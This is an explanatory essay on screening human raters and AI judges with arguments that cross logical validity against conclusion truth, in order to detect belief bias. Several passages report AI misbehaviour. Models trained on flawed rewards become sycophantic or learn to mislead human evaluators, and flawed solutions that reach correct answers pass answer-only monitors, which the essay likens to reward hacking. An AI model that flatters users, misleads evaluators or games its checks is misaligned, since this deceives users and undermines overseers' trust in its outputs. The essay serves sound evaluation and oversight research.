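# Screening human raters and AI judges with arguments whose validity and conclusion truth are crossed

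## Why an evaluator must judge an argument apart from its conclusion

AI developers rely on human raters and AI judges to evaluate what AI systems write. AI judges are models that grade or compare arguments, answers or solutions. Either kind of evaluator may accept an argument because its reasoning is valid, or merely because its conclusion sounds right. A test can separate these two reasons if it includes valid arguments for false conclusions and invalid arguments for true ones, as well as the more usual pairings. Four arguments about fruit cover the combinations.

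| | Conclusion true and widely believed | Conclusion false and widely disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All fruits grow on trees. Lemons are fruits. So lemons grow on trees. (congruent item) | All fruits grow on trees. Melons are fruits. So melons grow on trees. (conflict item) |
| Invalid | Some fruits grow on trees. Lemons are fruits. So lemons grow on trees. (conflict item) | Some fruits grow on trees. Melons are fruits. So melons grow on trees. (congruent item) |

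An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Both arguments in the top row are valid. If all fruits did grow on trees, melons would have to grow on trees too, and it makes no difference that real melons grow on vines along the ground. Changing "all" to "some" breaks the reasoning. The bottom right argument makes the break easy to see, because its premises are true and its conclusion is false, which cannot happen in a valid argument. The lemon argument beside it has exactly the same pattern and reaches a true conclusion by luck. (People dispute how strictly to read "follows" in everyday prose, but these four are clear cases.)

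A sound argument is a valid argument with true premises. Neither argument in the top row is sound, because many fruits do not grow on trees. The lemon argument becomes sound if "fruits" is changed to "citrus fruits" in both premises. No change to the premises can make the melon argument sound, because a valid argument for a false conclusion always has a false premise. An evaluator who checked only whether the premises were true would get all four items wrong.

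Conclusion truth is whether the conclusion is true. Believability is how likely a given evaluator or group thinks the conclusion is before seeing the argument. The two usually go together, but many shoppers would agree that bananas grow on trees, while a botanist would object that the banana plant is a giant herb. A conflict item is a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, or an invalid argument with a believable one. A congruent item is a valid argument with a believable conclusion, or an invalid argument with an unbelievable one. An invalid argument that bananas grow on trees is therefore a conflict item for those shoppers and a congruent item for the botanist.

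Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, and a well-known set of experiments from 1983 measured it in people. It shows up only on conflict items, which are valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions or invalid arguments with believable ones.

### Why ordinary test questions miss the problem

A test might consist of twenty congruent items, ten valid arguments for conclusions everyone believes and ten invalid arguments for conclusions nobody believes. An evaluator who ignores the reasoning and answers "valid" whenever the conclusion seems true would score twenty out of twenty. On a crossed test, with five items for each of the four combinations of validity and belief, the same evaluator would score ten, the average score from tossing a coin.

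Good reasoning mostly leads to true conclusions and mistakes mostly lead to false ones, so even a well-intentioned test built from ordinary solutions will contain few cases where the two differ. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three leading AI models had written to 79 hard physics questions. They labelled each solution for whether the final answer was right and, separately, for the first false step. They found that 130 solutions had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the correct answer through reasoning that contained an error.

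An evaluator that only checked final answers against an answer key would judge 213 of these solutions correctly, or 90%, but it would pass all 24 flawed solutions with correct answers. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of clean solutions passed, is meant to guard against lopsided samples, but it hardly helps here because the answer-only evaluator still scores 0.89. That is higher than the average of the eight AI models that Yeadon and colleagues tested, even when those models were given the correct answer. The count of 24 is somewhat uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label himself in 16 of those cases, but relabeling a few solutions would not change the conclusion.

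No solution in this sample reached a wrong answer through error-free reasoning, so one of the four combinations is missing. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false claim as an error, which makes their standard closer to soundness than to validity. Under that rule, a wrong answer to a well-posed question guarantees an error somewhere. Collecting more natural solutions would never supply this combination, so someone has to write valid arguments for false conclusions on purpose.

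AI judges seem to exploit the overlap between good reasoning and correct answers. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to grade solutions to maths problems. Every model graded at least 90.5% of solutions correctly when the answer and reasoning were both good, and at least 97.4% when both were bad. A model can do this well by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. All nine were less accurate when correct answers came with bad reasoning.

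A conclusion is evidence about the argument for it. In the physics sample, every wrong answer came with an error in the working, compared with 24 of the 154 correct answers (about 16%), so a reader who knows the answer is wrong has strong reason to suspect the working. But a false conclusion shows only that at least one premise or step is wrong, and the evaluator still has to read the argument to find out which. A true conclusion shows even less, since an argument can reach one by luck or through errors that cancel out. Judging an argument by its conclusion also requires the evaluator to know the answer already.

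### What happens when evaluators reward conclusions

As Coyne (2026) describes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, human raters in AI training usually rank a model's possible responses. Developers use the rankings to build a second model, called a reward model, whose scores steer the first one's training. AI judges do a wider range of work. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) sort this work into grading outputs, improving models through rewards or feedback, and building datasets.

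In both cases an evaluator's small preference can grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mathematically for sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward responses, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and that the reward model gives 1 to agreeing responses and 0 to correcting ones. Agreement rises to about 54% with β at 1 and about 76% with β at 2. Training has shifted probability towards the responses that the reward model scores higher, without teaching the model anything new about the subject.

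Reward models sometimes score responses that endorse a user's mistake above responses that correct it. For each question containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

It is less certain that belief bias in raters causes this. Shapira and colleagues suggest it as one possibility, since a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the response that matches it. They conjecture that the effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the responses. But a rater might also prefer agreement because it seems kinder, while knowing that it is wrong, and a reasoning test that would catch the first kind of rater would quite possibly miss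 this one.

This pressure also exists outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Those users were reacting to a product and had not been asked to assess reasoning, so the episode is evidence about rewarding approval in general, not about belief bias in particular.

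In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on a learned reward raised human approval of a model's answers by between 6.0% and 14.3%, depending on the task and the reward, but barely raised the share of correct answers. People also became more likely to accept wrong answers. When the researchers used a reward without the learned reward's flaws, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that much of the problem came from the reward, which is why the quality of the evaluators behind a reward matters.

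Evaluators also check finished work, and a bias towards conclusions leads them to accept flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer. The three AI judges in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) hardly reacted to errors planted in the steps of a maths solution as long as the final answer stayed correct. Yeadon and colleagues compare such solutions to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets an acceptable result by unacceptable means. A monitor that checks only results will approve reward hacking of this kind.

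If an evaluator's verdict depends only on how plausible the conclusion seemed beforehand, the verdict would have been the same without the argument. This problem is worst on questions whose answer nobody knows, because the developer can't look the answer up and gets only the evaluator's original guess instead of a check on the reasoning.

### Irving and Askell's question about judges

In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, raised the question of how to choose judges for debate. Debate is a proposed way of training AI in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that honest arguments win when both sides play as well as possible. A judge could then reach correct answers to questions well beyond their own ability, because following an argument is often easier than inventing it.

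That hope depends on the judge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. Misleading claims lose if a strong judge notices when the other side exposes them. But a judge with heavy confirmation bias accepts weak evidence for what they already believed, so the debaters learn to supply it. This suggests debate might work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell call this "only intuition" and add that the region in between could be very large, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

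If there is a threshold, somebody has to find out who is above it. Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years, and Irving and Askell hope that there may be "superjudges" too. They also ask whether good judges can be told from bad ones, and suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or experts. They warn that a filter for judges could itself bias the choice of judges. Ideally, they write, a filter would need no independent source of truth, although researchers would need one at first to check whether the filter works. They want to use debate where no other source of truth exists, because developers could train directly on such a source if they had one.

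A crossed set of arguments avoids part of this difficulty because its answer key depends on whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The person scoring it therefore doesn't need to know the answers to the questions the judge will later face. Agreement with other judges is a weaker filter, since judges who share a false belief will agree that a bad argument for it is good.

The set does not show whether judging ability carries over from one domain to another, which Irving and Askell also ask. They point out that expertise often fails to carry over and think that skill at evaluating arguments might do better, but they present this as something to test. They also want to know how well judges do against the strongest debaters, who will look for a judge's weak spots. An argument about melons is not written to fool anyone. A person who fails on it is unlikely to judge debates well, but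 passing it falls far short of showing that they can hold up against a skilled opponent.

### Screening sets and calibration sets

Developers use a screening set to decide who or what may serve as an evaluator. They use a calibration set, whose items have known answers, to measure, correct or train evaluators already at work. The same fruit arguments could be used in either set. Suppose a rater accepts 40% of invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable. A developer who was screening might reject that rater, while one who was calibrating might keep them, give them some practice, and send the arguments they approve to a second reader when the conclusion is believable.

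Coyne likewise treats choosing human raters and checking their work as separate design decisions. Choosing raters includes setting qualifications and removing people who give too many unexpected responses. Their work can then be checked against each other's or against "gold" labels from the designers. For AI judges, screening means choosing a model and a prompt, and the usual practice differs from a reasoning test. According to *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), people typically tune the AI judge, run it on all their cases, and then report how well its scores correlate with some reference measure. If the reference cases resemble the physics solutions, where the answer and the reasoning are nearly always both right or both wrong, an AI judge's scores could correlate well even if it only matched answers. The *LLJ Cards* guidelines include a question about whether the test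 set contained hard or edge cases. Conflict items would be a natural choice for these, though no developer appears to have published a screening programme built on a fully crossed set.

Screening for reasoning does not suit every rating job. Coyne distinguishes raters who supply evidence about a fact from raters who have a say because they represent the wider population. It makes sense to turn away people who cannot follow a proof when the task is to decide whether one works. But if the task is to find out what a community considers offensive, turning away everyone who fails a logic test would make the remaining raters unrepresentative of that community.

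## The standard of validity for everyday arguments

The four fruit arguments state every premise they need, which is unusual. Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premises* describes two samples of real arguments, one from scholarly books and one from calls to radio talk shows. The conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones. If a developer labeled arguments like these by the strict definition of validity, an evaluator who always answered "invalid" would be right more than 90% of the time. An evaluator who reasoned well but filled in premises the speakers plainly meant would get a very low score.

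An answer key therefore needs a stated standard of validity, and evaluators need to know what it is. A developer could require that the stated premises strictly entail the conclusion, require that they entail it when combined with a list of background facts, or rate on a scale how strongly the premises support it. The same argument can get different labels under these standards.

### Strict entailment

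Strict entailment is the standard already applied to the fruit arguments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives it as the definition of validity in classical logic. A developer could explain it to evaluators this way: "Suppose every premise is true, even if you know it is false. Use nothing else you know about the subject. Could the conclusion still be false?" If it could, the argument is invalid.

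Under this standard, the right answer doesn't depend on what the evaluator knows about the subject, so the botanist and the shopper can be scored with the same answer key. The drawback is that writers must state premises that a normal speaker would skip, which makes the items sound like a logic textbook. A smaller problem is that evaluators still have to use the meanings of words, which can leave the right answer unclear. "Whales are mammals, so whales are animals" is valid if being an animal is part of what "mammal" means, and invalid if it is a further fact about mammals. A careful writer would add the missing premise or drop the item.

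### Entailment with listed background facts

A developer can bring the items closer to normal speech by printing a few facts beside each argument. The instruction then becomes "Suppose that the premises and the listed facts are all true. Could the conclusion still be false?" The argument "Lemons are citrus fruits, so lemons grow on trees" is invalid on its own, but valid if the list includes the fact that all citrus fruits grow on trees. The list has to be closed, because if it ends with "and other common knowledge", evaluators will disagree about what is on it.

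When a valid argument has a false conclusion, the writer has to leave out of the list any fact that conflicts with the premises, however relevant it is. The melon argument, for example, starts from the premise that all fruits grow on trees. If the list included the fact that melons do not grow on trees, it would contradict the premises. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the melon argument would still count as valid, but so would an argument from the same premises to the opposite conclusion.

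### Degree of support

Many good arguments make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. For example, the case against a murder suspect might combine a witness, a ballistics report and a threatening email, none of which proves guilt. An argument's inductive strength is how likely its conclusion would be if its premises were true. Evaluators can rate this from 0 to 100.

A support scale allows strong arguments with true premises and false conclusions, which strict entailment rules out. Nearly all mammals give birth to live young, and platypuses are mammals, so it is reasonable to infer that platypuses give birth to live young. In fact they lay eggs. But an evaluator who knows this and is asked "Given these premises, how likely is the conclusion?" should answer zero. The same evaluator should answer close to 100 for the invalid lemon argument, since lemons do grow on trees whatever the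 premises are. On this wording, an evaluator who simply reports their beliefs gives correct answers. The developer needs to ask instead how likely the conclusion would seem to someone who knew only the premises. (Asking for a rating before and after the argument, and scoring the change, is another possibility, though there is little room for change when the evaluator is already sure.)

If the test is to have right and wrong answers, it also needs a threshold for "strong enough". Some standard examples of invalid reasoning still provide quite good evidence for their conclusions. "If it rained, the street is wet. The street is wet. So it rained" commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, but it may also be a sensible inference to the best explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as important in medicine, science and law. A strict answer key would mark this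 argument invalid, while a key that scores how well the premises support the conclusion might give it 80 out of 100.

### How acceptability brings truth back in

Informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, has its own well-known criteria for a good argument, which Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed in a 1977 textbook, *Logical Self-Defense*. The premises should be relevant, meaning that they give the conclusion at least some support; sufficient, meaning that they give it enough support to justify accepting it; and acceptable, which usually means true or reasonable to believe. Some thirty years later, Blair argued in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that the criteria still have a place, but in "much-modified roles".

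Researchers who build software to grade arguments adopted these criteria under the name "cogency". In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), an argument has high cogency if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) uses the same three criteria and describes the first as acceptability "of the truth" of the premises. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) gives the instructions that raters saw. Experts were told to accept a premise if they rationally thought it was true or saw no reason to doubt that it might be. Students got a simpler version, which said that each reason should be believable.

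The melon argument shows how the acceptability criterion affects a crossed set. Its premises are relevant to the conclusion and guarantee it, which is more than sufficiency requires. But the premise that all fruits grow on trees is false and most raters know it, so the argument gets a low mark for acceptability and probably for cogency too. The same will happen with any valid argument whose conclusion is false, because such an argument always has a false premise. A developer who used cogency as the answer key would therefore mark down the items meant to reward judging the reasoning alone. Cogency is a sensible standard in real life, where false premises matter, but for a crossed set, raters should either skip acceptability or score it separately. The philosopher Hans Hansen has argued more broadly that informal logic should not assess premise acceptability at all, though most informal logicians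 include it.

### One argument under all three standards

Hitchcock still uses Aristotle's example of an argument with a missing premise. Aristotle wrote that to show that Doreius has won a contest whose prize is a crown, it is enough to say that he has won at the Olympics. A speaker didn't need to add that Olympic victors received a crown, because everybody in ancient Greece knew it.

| Standard | What the evaluator may use | Result |
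|---|---|---|
| Strict entailment | Doreius won at the Olympics | Invalid: the prize could have been money |
| Background facts, crown on the list | The premise, and "Olympic victors receive a crown" | Valid |
| Background facts, crown not on the list | The premise and some other facts | Invalid |
| Degree of support, evaluator uses knowledge of ancient Greece | The premise and whatever the evaluator knows | Close to 100 |
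| Degree of support, evaluator thinks of the modern Games | The premise and whatever the evaluator knows | Low |

Under strict entailment or listed facts, an argument's label changes only when the developer changes the wording or the list. On the support scale, evaluators can give the same argument different labels unless the instructions limit what information they may use.

Aristotle's argument can be changed to "Doreius won at the Olympics, so he won a gold medal." The conclusion is false, since the ancient Games had no gold medals, and the argument is just as invalid under the strict standard. But a modern reader who has seen the Games on television could easily supply the missing premise, that Olympic winners get gold medals, and accept this version while rejecting Aristotle's. Such a reader may have judged each conclusion by its believability or filled each gap with what they took to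 be common knowledge. Researchers cannot tell which from the answers alone, so arguments with gaps make poor tests of belief bias.

### Missing premises and charity

Hitchcock describes a general method for filling the gap in an argument. The evaluator writes the argument as a single conditional statement, such as "If Doreius has won at the Olympics, then Doreius has won a crowned contest", and replaces the repeated name with a variable so that the statement covers everyone. The result is "Everyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest", and adding it makes the argument valid. But there is always more than one way to fill the gap, so the evaluator has to choose. "Every athletic contest awards a crown" would fill it too, but it is false. An evaluator who adds this broader premise will think the argument rests on a mistake, while one who adds the narrower premise will think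 well of the argument.

The usual advice is to read an argument charitably, in whatever way makes it most credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that in many cases this means adding the weakest premise that connects the stated premises to the conclusion. Taken literally, this advice makes every argument valid, because the weakest such premise is always "if these premises are true, then so is this conclusion", which can be added to any argument.

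Govier's chapter, also called *The Problem of Missing Premises*, explains why this is a bad result. If critics may add whatever an argument needs, there are no fallacies left, because all arguments become equally good as reasoning and only the truth of their premises can separate good from bad. Trying to be more faithful to the speaker doesn't always help. Govier added natural-seeming premises to two very short arguments about common sense in Voltaire's day and found that they might need seven or more to become valid. She doubts that the speaker meant them all. If evaluators were this generous, a crossed set would lose its bottom row. The invalid lemon argument, for example, would become valid once a reader added the true premise "If some fruits grow on trees and lemons are fruits, then lemons grow on trees".

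Teaching material from McGraw Hill gives a clear example of charity going too far. A speaker claims that if they are not thirsty, their food had no salt in it. They are thirsty, so they conclude that the food did have salt. This common fallacy is called denying the antecedent. An elaborate extra premise about thirst and salt would make the argument valid, but the speaker much more likely reasoned badly.

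Hitchcock's deeper objection is that such inferences have no gap. He argues that people who draw conclusions in this way are not aware of having left anything out, even when they reason alone, and he thinks logical entailment is only one kind of "following from". On his view, Doreius's victory at the Olympics does support the conclusion, because the general statement behind the inference is true and would also hold for other people who might have won. If he is right, a strict answer key marks some good everyday inferences as invalid. A developer can accept this and still use the strict standard, because evaluators are told to apply a particular rule. But passing the test is then weaker evidence that someone can judge ordinary arguments well.

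In practice, a screening set should specify which unstated premises evaluators may add. Under strict entailment they may add none, and under listed facts they may add only those on the list. The same rule should apply to maths solutions from which researchers have deleted a step, since a capable reader will often fill in the missing step without noticing.

### Words that competent evaluators read differently

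An evaluator can reason well and still disagree with the answer key, even when every premise is stated. The word "some" is a common cause. Logicians use it to mean "at least one, and possibly all", but in conversation it usually suggests "not all". For example, "Some fruits grow on trees, so some fruits do not grow on trees" is invalid in logic, because the premise would still be true if every fruit grew on a tree. Someone who reads "some" as "some but not all" will call the argument valid, and on that reading they are right. Because the conclusion is true and believable, their answer will be scored as an error indistinguishable from belief bias. Replacing "some" with "at least one, and possibly all" removes the problem, though the wording is clumsier.

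Some arguments are valid only if "all A are B" implies that there are As, an implication called existential import. An example is "All dragons are reptiles, and all dragons breathe fire, so some reptiles breathe fire." This is valid in Aristotle's logic. It is invalid in modern logic, where both premises are true if there are no dragons, even if no reptile breathes fire. Of the 24 patterns of syllogism (an argument with two premises of this kind) that traditional logic accepts, nine are valid only if the things in question exist. The writer can avoid these nine or add a premise such as "there are dragons".

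"Valid" is probably the riskiest word to put in the instructions. People say "that's a valid point" when they mean that it is reasonable or true. An evaluator who takes the word this way will reject the valid melon argument because melons don't grow on trees, and the developer will mistake a difference in vocabulary for a failure of reasoning. Some informal logicians also use "valid" for arguments that make a conclusion merely probable. It is better to leave the word out and ask "If the premises were true, would the conclusion have to be true?" The developer can put this question above every item in case evaluators forget it.

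### Securing the labels

Once a developer has fixed the standard and the wording, each item needs a label that other people can check. For simple arguments, the developer can determine the label by logic. The fruit arguments involve three properties: being a fruit, growing on trees, and being a lemon (or a melon). Any object has or lacks each property, so there are eight kinds of object. A situation is defined by which of these kinds exist, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible situations. An argument is valid if none of them makes its premises true and its conclusion false, and a short program can check them all.

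The program checks the translation, though, not the English sentence. Hitchcock warns that translating ordinary language into logical notation takes judgment and can be complicated, so two people should translate each item separately. It also helps to write out a counterexample in words for every invalid item. For the invalid lemon argument, this could be a world where apples grow on trees and lemons grow on vines. A reader who disputes the label can then say what is wrong with the counterexample. Failing to think of a counterexample is weaker evidence of validity than a counterexample is of invalidity, so labels of "valid" need a proof or a complete search.

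Independent experts can catch problems that a program cannot, such as a second natural reading of the English. They should work from the same instructions as the evaluators and should not see the answer key. Agreement among experts seems to depend heavily on the question. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* measured agreement on 15 aspects of argument quality with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. Alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. According to Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, the ratings came from three experts chosen from seven because they agreed in a pilot study. Experts picked at random might well agree less.

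Asking a simpler question does not necessarily improve agreement. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes earlier work in which raters chose arguments they would recommend to a friend for a speech. Average agreement was only 0.12 on a similar scale. The question was easy to understand, but each rater was free to decide what makes an argument worth recommending.

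Comparing two pieces of reasoning worked better in the experiments reported in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023). Teams of volunteers had solved a range of problems and written up their reasons, and raters chose the better justified of two write-ups at a time. Guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Six experts, who had all trained in logic or the psychology of reasoning and had taught logic, agreed with each other 81% of the time. Raters without special training, recruited online, agreed 71% of the time.

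Marcoci and colleagues also found that experts preferred the write-up with the more accurate answer in 74.4% of comparisons overall, with 92% for a set of syllogisms and 44% for a probability problem that few teams had solved. The experts' result on syllogisms is encouraging, but these figures can't be used to check the labels for a crossed set, because a rater who ignored the reasons and looked up the answer would have scored 100%.

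Experts will still disagree about some items. If one of them made a mistake, discussion will usually settle it. If both readings are defensible, the developer can rewrite the item, remove it, or accept both labels. Removal is safest for a screening set, because it would be unfair to reject someone over a disputed item. But it also makes the set easier and less like real work, since disputed items are often the ones that resemble everyday arguments. A calibration set can keep a few disputed items with both labels to find out how evaluators resolve the ambiguity.

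### When more than one answer is reasonable

Marcoci and colleagues made their raters choose one of the two write-ups, and they suspect that an "equally good" option would have greatly increased agreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how such forced choices affect the selection of AI judges. They use "rating indeterminacy" to mean that a single rater thinks more than one answer could be correct, because the instructions are vague or context is missing, as distinct from disagreement between raters.

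When raters must choose between "follows" and "does not follow", their answers don't show how many of them thought both were reasonable. Suppose that 100 raters judge an argument, and 60 answer "follows" while 40 answer "does not follow". Perhaps 60 were certain that it follows and 40 were certain that it doesn't. Or perhaps 45 were certain that it follows, 25 were certain that it doesn't, and 30 thought both answers reasonable and split evenly. Both cases produce the same counts, but 60 raters found "follows" acceptable in the first case and 75 did in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of rating, nobody can recover how many raters find an answer acceptable from forced choices unless the instructions say what to do when both answers seem right.

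This matters because AI judges and people may break ties differently. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, including tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. They chose an AI judge the usual way, by its agreement with people's forced choices, and compared it with the judge that best matched all the answers people would have accepted. The gap was largest on a task about toxic comments, where the judge chosen the usual way performed 30% worse and the better judge ranked second to last on forced-choice agreement.

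The 30% figure depends on an assumption about which other answers people would have accepted. The researchers had only people's real forced choices, so they simulated the other acceptable answers across a range of plausible values. The damage also varied by task. On one collection of sentence pairs about entailment, the usual method picked the right judge when people's forced choices were assumed to be the only answers they would accept. The models are now old, but the loss of information does not depend on their age and would affect any test that forces an answer to an ambiguous question.

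They first recommend specifying the task fully, for example by adding a "maybe" option and explaining when to use it. Where this is impossible, raters should mark every answer they find reasonable. If forced choices already exist, a small extra sample with both kinds of rating can help correct them. In their experiments, 100 such items were nearly as good as complete data. If only forced choices are available, they advise comparing the whole spread of answers, not only the most popular one.

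A developer could use the "mark every reasonable answer" format when trying out items. If many careful people mark both "follows" and "does not follow" for an item, it probably has a hidden premise or an ambiguous word. Once the developer removes these items, the final screening set can go back to a simple choice.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Longer arguments also raise the question of how to combine judgments of single steps into a verdict on the whole. Ought, a research organisation, tried one answer in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built a small tree of support, with subclaims under the main claim and short quotations under each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each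 step.

Each judge saw one step and rated how likely its claim was, given the support for it. For the top step, judges had to assume the subclaims were true and rate how likely the main claim was. At least four people judged every step, and the researchers analysed 49 trees with 2,722 judgments in all. An argument failed if the judges thought any of its steps was unlikely to hold.

This weakest-link rule suits deductive arguments, since with one broken step the premises no longer guarantee the conclusion. It also magnifies small errors by the judges. If they wrongly reject a good step 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will accept an argument with five good steps only 59% of the time.

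Ought's results show something like this pattern. With the most favourable settings, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. It was 69% correct overall, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. With other ways of combining the judges' ratings, accuracy was as low as 55%. A simpler version, with quotations placed directly under the main claim, got 65%, and Ought did not find clear evidence that the extra layer helped.

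The judges could not have relied on prior beliefs about the claims, because when they saw a claim with no support, their median rating was 50% whether it was true or false. Missing premises explain a large part of the errors. Ought examined nine false claims that the method had accepted under a middling setting. In eight of them, judges had overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but not whether the politics caused the excitement. The judges seem to have assumed that link. The reviewer was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history.

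Other errors came as much from the answer key as from the judges. For the claim that a film was about high-school activists, the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review, which the judges couldn't see, made it clear that the characters were immature adults. The judges could reasonably rate the step as likely on the evidence they had. Ought marked verdicts by whether the main claim was true, so accepting this claim counted as a mistake. A key based on support would have marked acceptance as correct, so the argument is a naturally occurring example of good support for a false conclusion.

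Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought took this as a sign that the task was not clear enough and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

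## Building items in all four combinations of validity and truth

A writer can build items for three of the four combinations using only true premises. The fourth, a valid argument with a false conclusion, must have at least one false premise, as the melon argument does.

A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, which gives evaluators a reason to reject it that has nothing to do with the reasoning. A rater might follow every inference correctly but misunderstand the task and accept only sound arguments. If the writer has used true premises wherever possible, this rater will accept the valid arguments with true conclusions and reject everything else, which is right for three of the four combinations and wrong for valid arguments with false conclusions. Belief bias causes mistakes on those arguments too, so the developer might mistake the rater's misunderstanding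 for belief bias.

The writer can avoid this by giving every item a false premise, whether its conclusion is true or false. The same rater will then reject every item and score 50%, so the developer can see that the conclusions made no difference. Only the valid fruit arguments from the first section have a false premise, so anyone who noticed the pattern could answer "valid" whenever a premise was false and get all four arguments right.

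### Dealing with the false premise

Putting a false premise in every item makes the answers easier to interpret, but evaluators may still object to the premises. The simplest remedy is to instruct them to accept the premises. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a large set of logic problems and told the models they tested to "assume that all premises in the paragraph are true" and to ignore what they already knew. Such an instruction takes little effort to add and works with any kind of argument. But evaluators have to remember it and be able to follow it, which is harder when a premise is absurd than when it is mildly wrong.

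Another remedy is to use an invented word in the premises, so that the reader can't tell which premise is false. "All whales are blargs. All blargs are fish. So all whales are fish" is valid and has a false conclusion, so at least one premise must be false. The second is false if blargs are sea creatures, and the first is false if they are trout.

Item writers should invent only the term that links the premises, because the conclusion needs real words. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) describes 40 handwritten syllogisms, each with a variant that replaces the meaningful terms with words like "blargs" and "zimons". People have no prior beliefs about these invented things, so the variants belong to none of the four combinations. They are useful for measuring how hard an argument pattern is when belief has no influence.

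Invented words can also change how people answer. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that both people and language models were slightly biased towards calling syllogisms with nonsense words valid. The models are now old, but the human result alone justifies using invented words in all four combinations or in none. Readers may also guess at a word's meaning, and someone who decides that blargs are probably sea creatures will again object that not all sea creatures are fish.

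The developer can also ask two questions, "Is any premise false?" and "If the premises were true, would the conclusion have to be true?", and score only the second. The first gives evaluators a place to record their objection to a premise. This roughly doubles the work, and asking about the premises first might make it harder for evaluators to ignore a false one when they judge validity, so both orders are worth trying on a small sample. For a screening set, a clear instruction and a false premise in every item are probably enough. Two questions suit a calibration set better, because there the developer wants to know why an evaluator went wrong.

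### A matched set of four

The writer starts by choosing a valid argument pattern and an invalid one that differs from it as little as possible. One such pair is:

- Valid: All A are B. All B are C. So all A are C.
- Invalid: All A are B. All C are B. So all A are C.

The only change is the order of the terms in the second premise. The invalid pattern fails because A and C can both be kinds of B without overlapping, the way cats and dogs are both animals.

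Next, the writer needs two conclusions about the same subject, one true and one false, such as "all whales are mammals" and "all whales are fish". The intended evaluators should believe the first and disbelieve the second, and the writer has to check this by asking a sample of them. The claim that bananas grow on trees would fail this check because many people believe it, even though it is false.

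The writer then looks for a linking term that makes the second premise false in every version. "Sea creatures" works here.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All whales are sea creatures. All sea creatures are mammals. So all whales are mammals. | All whales are sea creatures. All sea creatures are fish. So all whales are fish. |
| Invalid | All whales are sea creatures. All mammals are sea creatures. So all whales are mammals. | All whales are sea creatures. All fish are sea creatures. So all whales are fish. |

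The second premise is false in each case because crabs are sea creatures but neither mammals nor fish, cows are mammals that live on land, and trout can live in rivers. All four arguments have fifteen words and no negations. If a rater accepts the valid argument about mammals and rejects the valid one about fish, the cause can't be a difference in length, negation, or whether a premise is false.

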